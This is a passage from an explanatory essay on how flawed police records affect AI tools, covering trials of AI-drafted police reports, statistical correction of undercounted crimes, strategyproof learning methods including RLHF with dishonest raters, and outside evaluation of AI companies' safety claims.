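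California has since required police to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the final report, along with an audit trail (as summarized by CalMatters). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 524, on October 10, 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. EFF's findings predate the law, so Axon may have since changed the product to comply.

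Most of the research concerns how long reports take. Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, 42 of whom used Draft One. Across 755 reports, the software did not significantly change the time from opening a report to submitting it. The main estimate was too imprecise to be informative because a few reports took extremely long. Among the 732 reports that took less than four hours, those by the Draft One group took about two minutes longer on average, with a 95% range from roughly six minutes faster to ten minutes slower. These reports took about 50 minutes without the software, so a large saving is unlikely in Manchester. Axon had publicised one officer's account of an 82% reduction.

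Other departments report different results. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, told KQED that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it. But unless the department chose at random which reports to write with the software, officers may have used it mainly for simple incidents.

The Manchester trial measured only time, not accuracy, completeness or the effect on court cases. In a later blind test by Adams et al., 92 experienced supervisors rated the quality of 80 reports and could not identify the AI-assisted ones better than by chance. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy (*p* = 0.038) but found no difference in overall quality, and approved about 22% of each kind. The supervisors rated six qualities, so one *p*-value this low could easily arise by chance, and they were judging how accurate the reports seemed. Both limits weaken the result as evidence that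 AI makes reports less accurate, which is how the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that opposes the technology, presented it.

Neither study tested whether officers using AI classified crimes differently. A researcher could test this by assigning the software at random and having outsiders classify each incident from the full recording.

### Correcting the counts with checked cases

A developer who can't change the records can still measure their errors by independently establishing what happened in a small set of cases and estimating the recording rate from them. The developer can then use that rate to correct the rest of the data.

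To estimate how many crimes are missing from police records, a developer has to start with a sample of crimes collected independently of the police. In the earlier example, area A had 120 burglaries, of which police recorded 90, and area B had 100, of which they recorded 95. Suppose a household survey finds 60 of A's burglaries, and 45 of those are in the police records. The estimated recording rate is then 75%, and 90 ÷ 0.75 gives the true count of 120. If a similar survey puts B's rate at 95%, its corrected count is 100, and A now ranks above B. To train a model on individual reports, the developer would weight each report from A by 1.33 and each report from B by 1.05.

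The correction is only as good as the estimated rates:

| Estimated rates in A and B | Corrected burglaries in A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 95% (the true rates) | 120 and 100 | Correct |
| 60% and 95% | 150 and 100 | Right order, but A's lead is far too large |
| 88% and 95% | 102 and 100 | Right order, but A's lead nearly disappears |
| 95% and 95% | 95 and 100 | Wrong order |
| 84% and 84% (the average for both areas) | 107 and 113 | Wrong order |

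The fourth row could come from a biased check. If the developer used only insurance claims, it might find that police had recorded 95% of burglaries in both areas, because insured owners want a police report. The last row shows that an average rate doesn't help, because dividing both counts by the same number can't change their order.

A small survey also makes the correction imprecise. If the survey had found only 20 of A's burglaries, chance could easily have put the estimated rate between 58% and 92%, which gives a corrected count between 98 and 155. With 60 burglaries, the range narrows to between 108 and 134, but finding that many, half of the area's total, would require surveying about half of its households. A developer could save money by pooling several areas or years, but it would then have to assume that they share a recording rate, and downgrading makes that assumption unsafe.

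Misfiled crimes are much easier to check because they are already in the database. In the earlier example, precinct staff recorded half of the laptop thefts worth more than $1,000 as petit larcenies. A developer who phoned the owners in 100 of the laptop thefts recorded as petit larcenies would find that about 82 were grand larcenies. Repeating this in each of the 76 precincts New York had in Schoolcraft's time would have taken 7,600 calls, far fewer than the 100,000 or more complaints that the department's auditors now review each year. The check would fail in cases where the owner exaggerated the laptop's value, or where an officer also changed the description of the property so that it no longer mentioned a laptop.

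Weighting assumes that the missing crimes resemble the recorded ones. When they don't, a corrected forecast can still identify the wrong places, as happened in the Bogotá simulation. Weighting also can't restore a kind of crime that police never record.

The developer should also set aside some checked cases and report the model's accuracy on those alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 thefts, the model that copied the wrong labels scored 100% on the recorded labels and the accurate model scored 90%, but on checked labels the scores are reversed. The developer also needs to replace these cases with newly checked ones over time, because recording rates change when a department comes under scrutiny or a new commander takes over.

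### Methods that make lying pointless

A developer can instead design the learning method so that nobody can gain by giving it false data, a property economists call strategyproofness. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, give the example of the fashion chain Zara, which forecast demand partly from its store managers' requests. The managers' pay depended heavily on their own stores' sales, and researchers who worked on the system believed that managers often asked for more stock than they needed.

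Averaging people's reports gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two people supply data for a single prediction, and one believes the answer is 2 while the other believes it is 0. A method that minimises squared error predicts the average, 1. If the first person reports 4 instead of 2, the prediction becomes 2, which is what that person wanted.

The median is much harder to manipulate. If three people want 0, 2 and 5, the median is 2. The third person can report 500 and the median will still be 2, while a report below 2 would only move it further from 5. The median minimises absolute error. Dekel and colleagues proved that a broad class of models trained to minimise absolute error has the same protection, even against groups who lie together, as long as each contributor cares about only one data point.

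When contributors care about several points, they can again gain by lying. Suppose one person's true values are 1, 1 and 0, another's are 0, 0 and 1, and the method breaks the tie by predicting 0. If the first person reports 1, 1 and 1, the prediction becomes 1, which matches two of that person's three true values instead of one.

Dekel and colleagues' solution, called project-and-fit, finds the single prediction that best suits each contributor, replaces all of that person's data with it, and then fits the combined data. If the model is a single predicted number or a straight line through zero, nobody can gain by lying, but the total error can be up to three times the minimum. They also proved that no method that removes the incentive to lie can guarantee a smaller error without using payments. Contributors can still manipulate project-and-fit when the model can be any straight line.

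Payments can avoid this loss of accuracy. Each contributor pays more when the model's errors on everyone else's data are larger, which removes the incentive to distort the model for one's own benefit. But contributors can still collude, and charging people for their data is often impractical. For linear regression judged by squared error, Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2020) proved that any strategyproof method without payments has at least twice the minimum error on some datasets.

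The loss can be greater for language models trained on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that with one existing method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one in which no rater can gain by lying, will in some cases achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit, or a tenth with ten raters.

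The proof draws on a classic result about voting. If there are more than two options, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can produce a result that is bad for nearly everyone.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise that leaves raters a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each rater's preferences with a margin of uncertainty, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result within those margins. The most a rater can gain by lying roughly halves when each rater supplies four times as many comparisons. With enough raters and comparisons, the result approaches the best possible one. But the guarantees require that preferences follow a simple linear formula and that the model can adjust each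 feature independently. Real language models may not meet either condition.

None of these methods would have stopped downgrading in New York, because the officers wanted a lower crime count and had no interest in influencing a model. The median also gives no protection when most contributors lie in the same direction. If five precincts each have 100 burglaries and three record only 80, the median is 80. These methods are better suited to dealing with raters who want to push a shared model towards their own views.

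### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies are also measured organisations when they report on the safety of their own models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

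### When to refuse the data

Whether a developer should refuse altered records depends on what the model is for. Patternizr can still be useful with some thefts missing, because an analyst can check each suggested match and a real match is valuable even if the list is incomplete. A model that ranks precincts by their recorded thefts is much harder to justify. The ranking depends directly on differences in how precincts record thefts, which nobody has measured, and a commander who knows about it has one more reason to keep the count low.

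The developer should leave the records out if it has no independent way to estimate their errors and those errors could change the decision. More data of the same kind won't help, and neither will a warning in the documentation if users can't act on it. Sometimes the developer can narrow the task instead. Homicide counts, for example, agree well with medical examiners' records, so a model of homicides could be sound even in a city where petty theft records are too unreliable to model.

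According to EFF, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that they would not accept any narrative written with the help of AI, although they hoped such reports would become reliable. Refusing the whole category loses whatever benefit the software offers, but it keeps statements of uncertain authorship out of the prosecutors' cases.

Developers can also avoid relying on old records by measuring results directly in a trial. Chohlas-Wood, who helped build Patternizr, argues that police should test AI tools rigorously before adopting them permanently. He cites New York's month-long trial of scanners meant to detect guns on people entering the subway. The scanners led police to 12 knives and no guns, and produced 118 false alarms.
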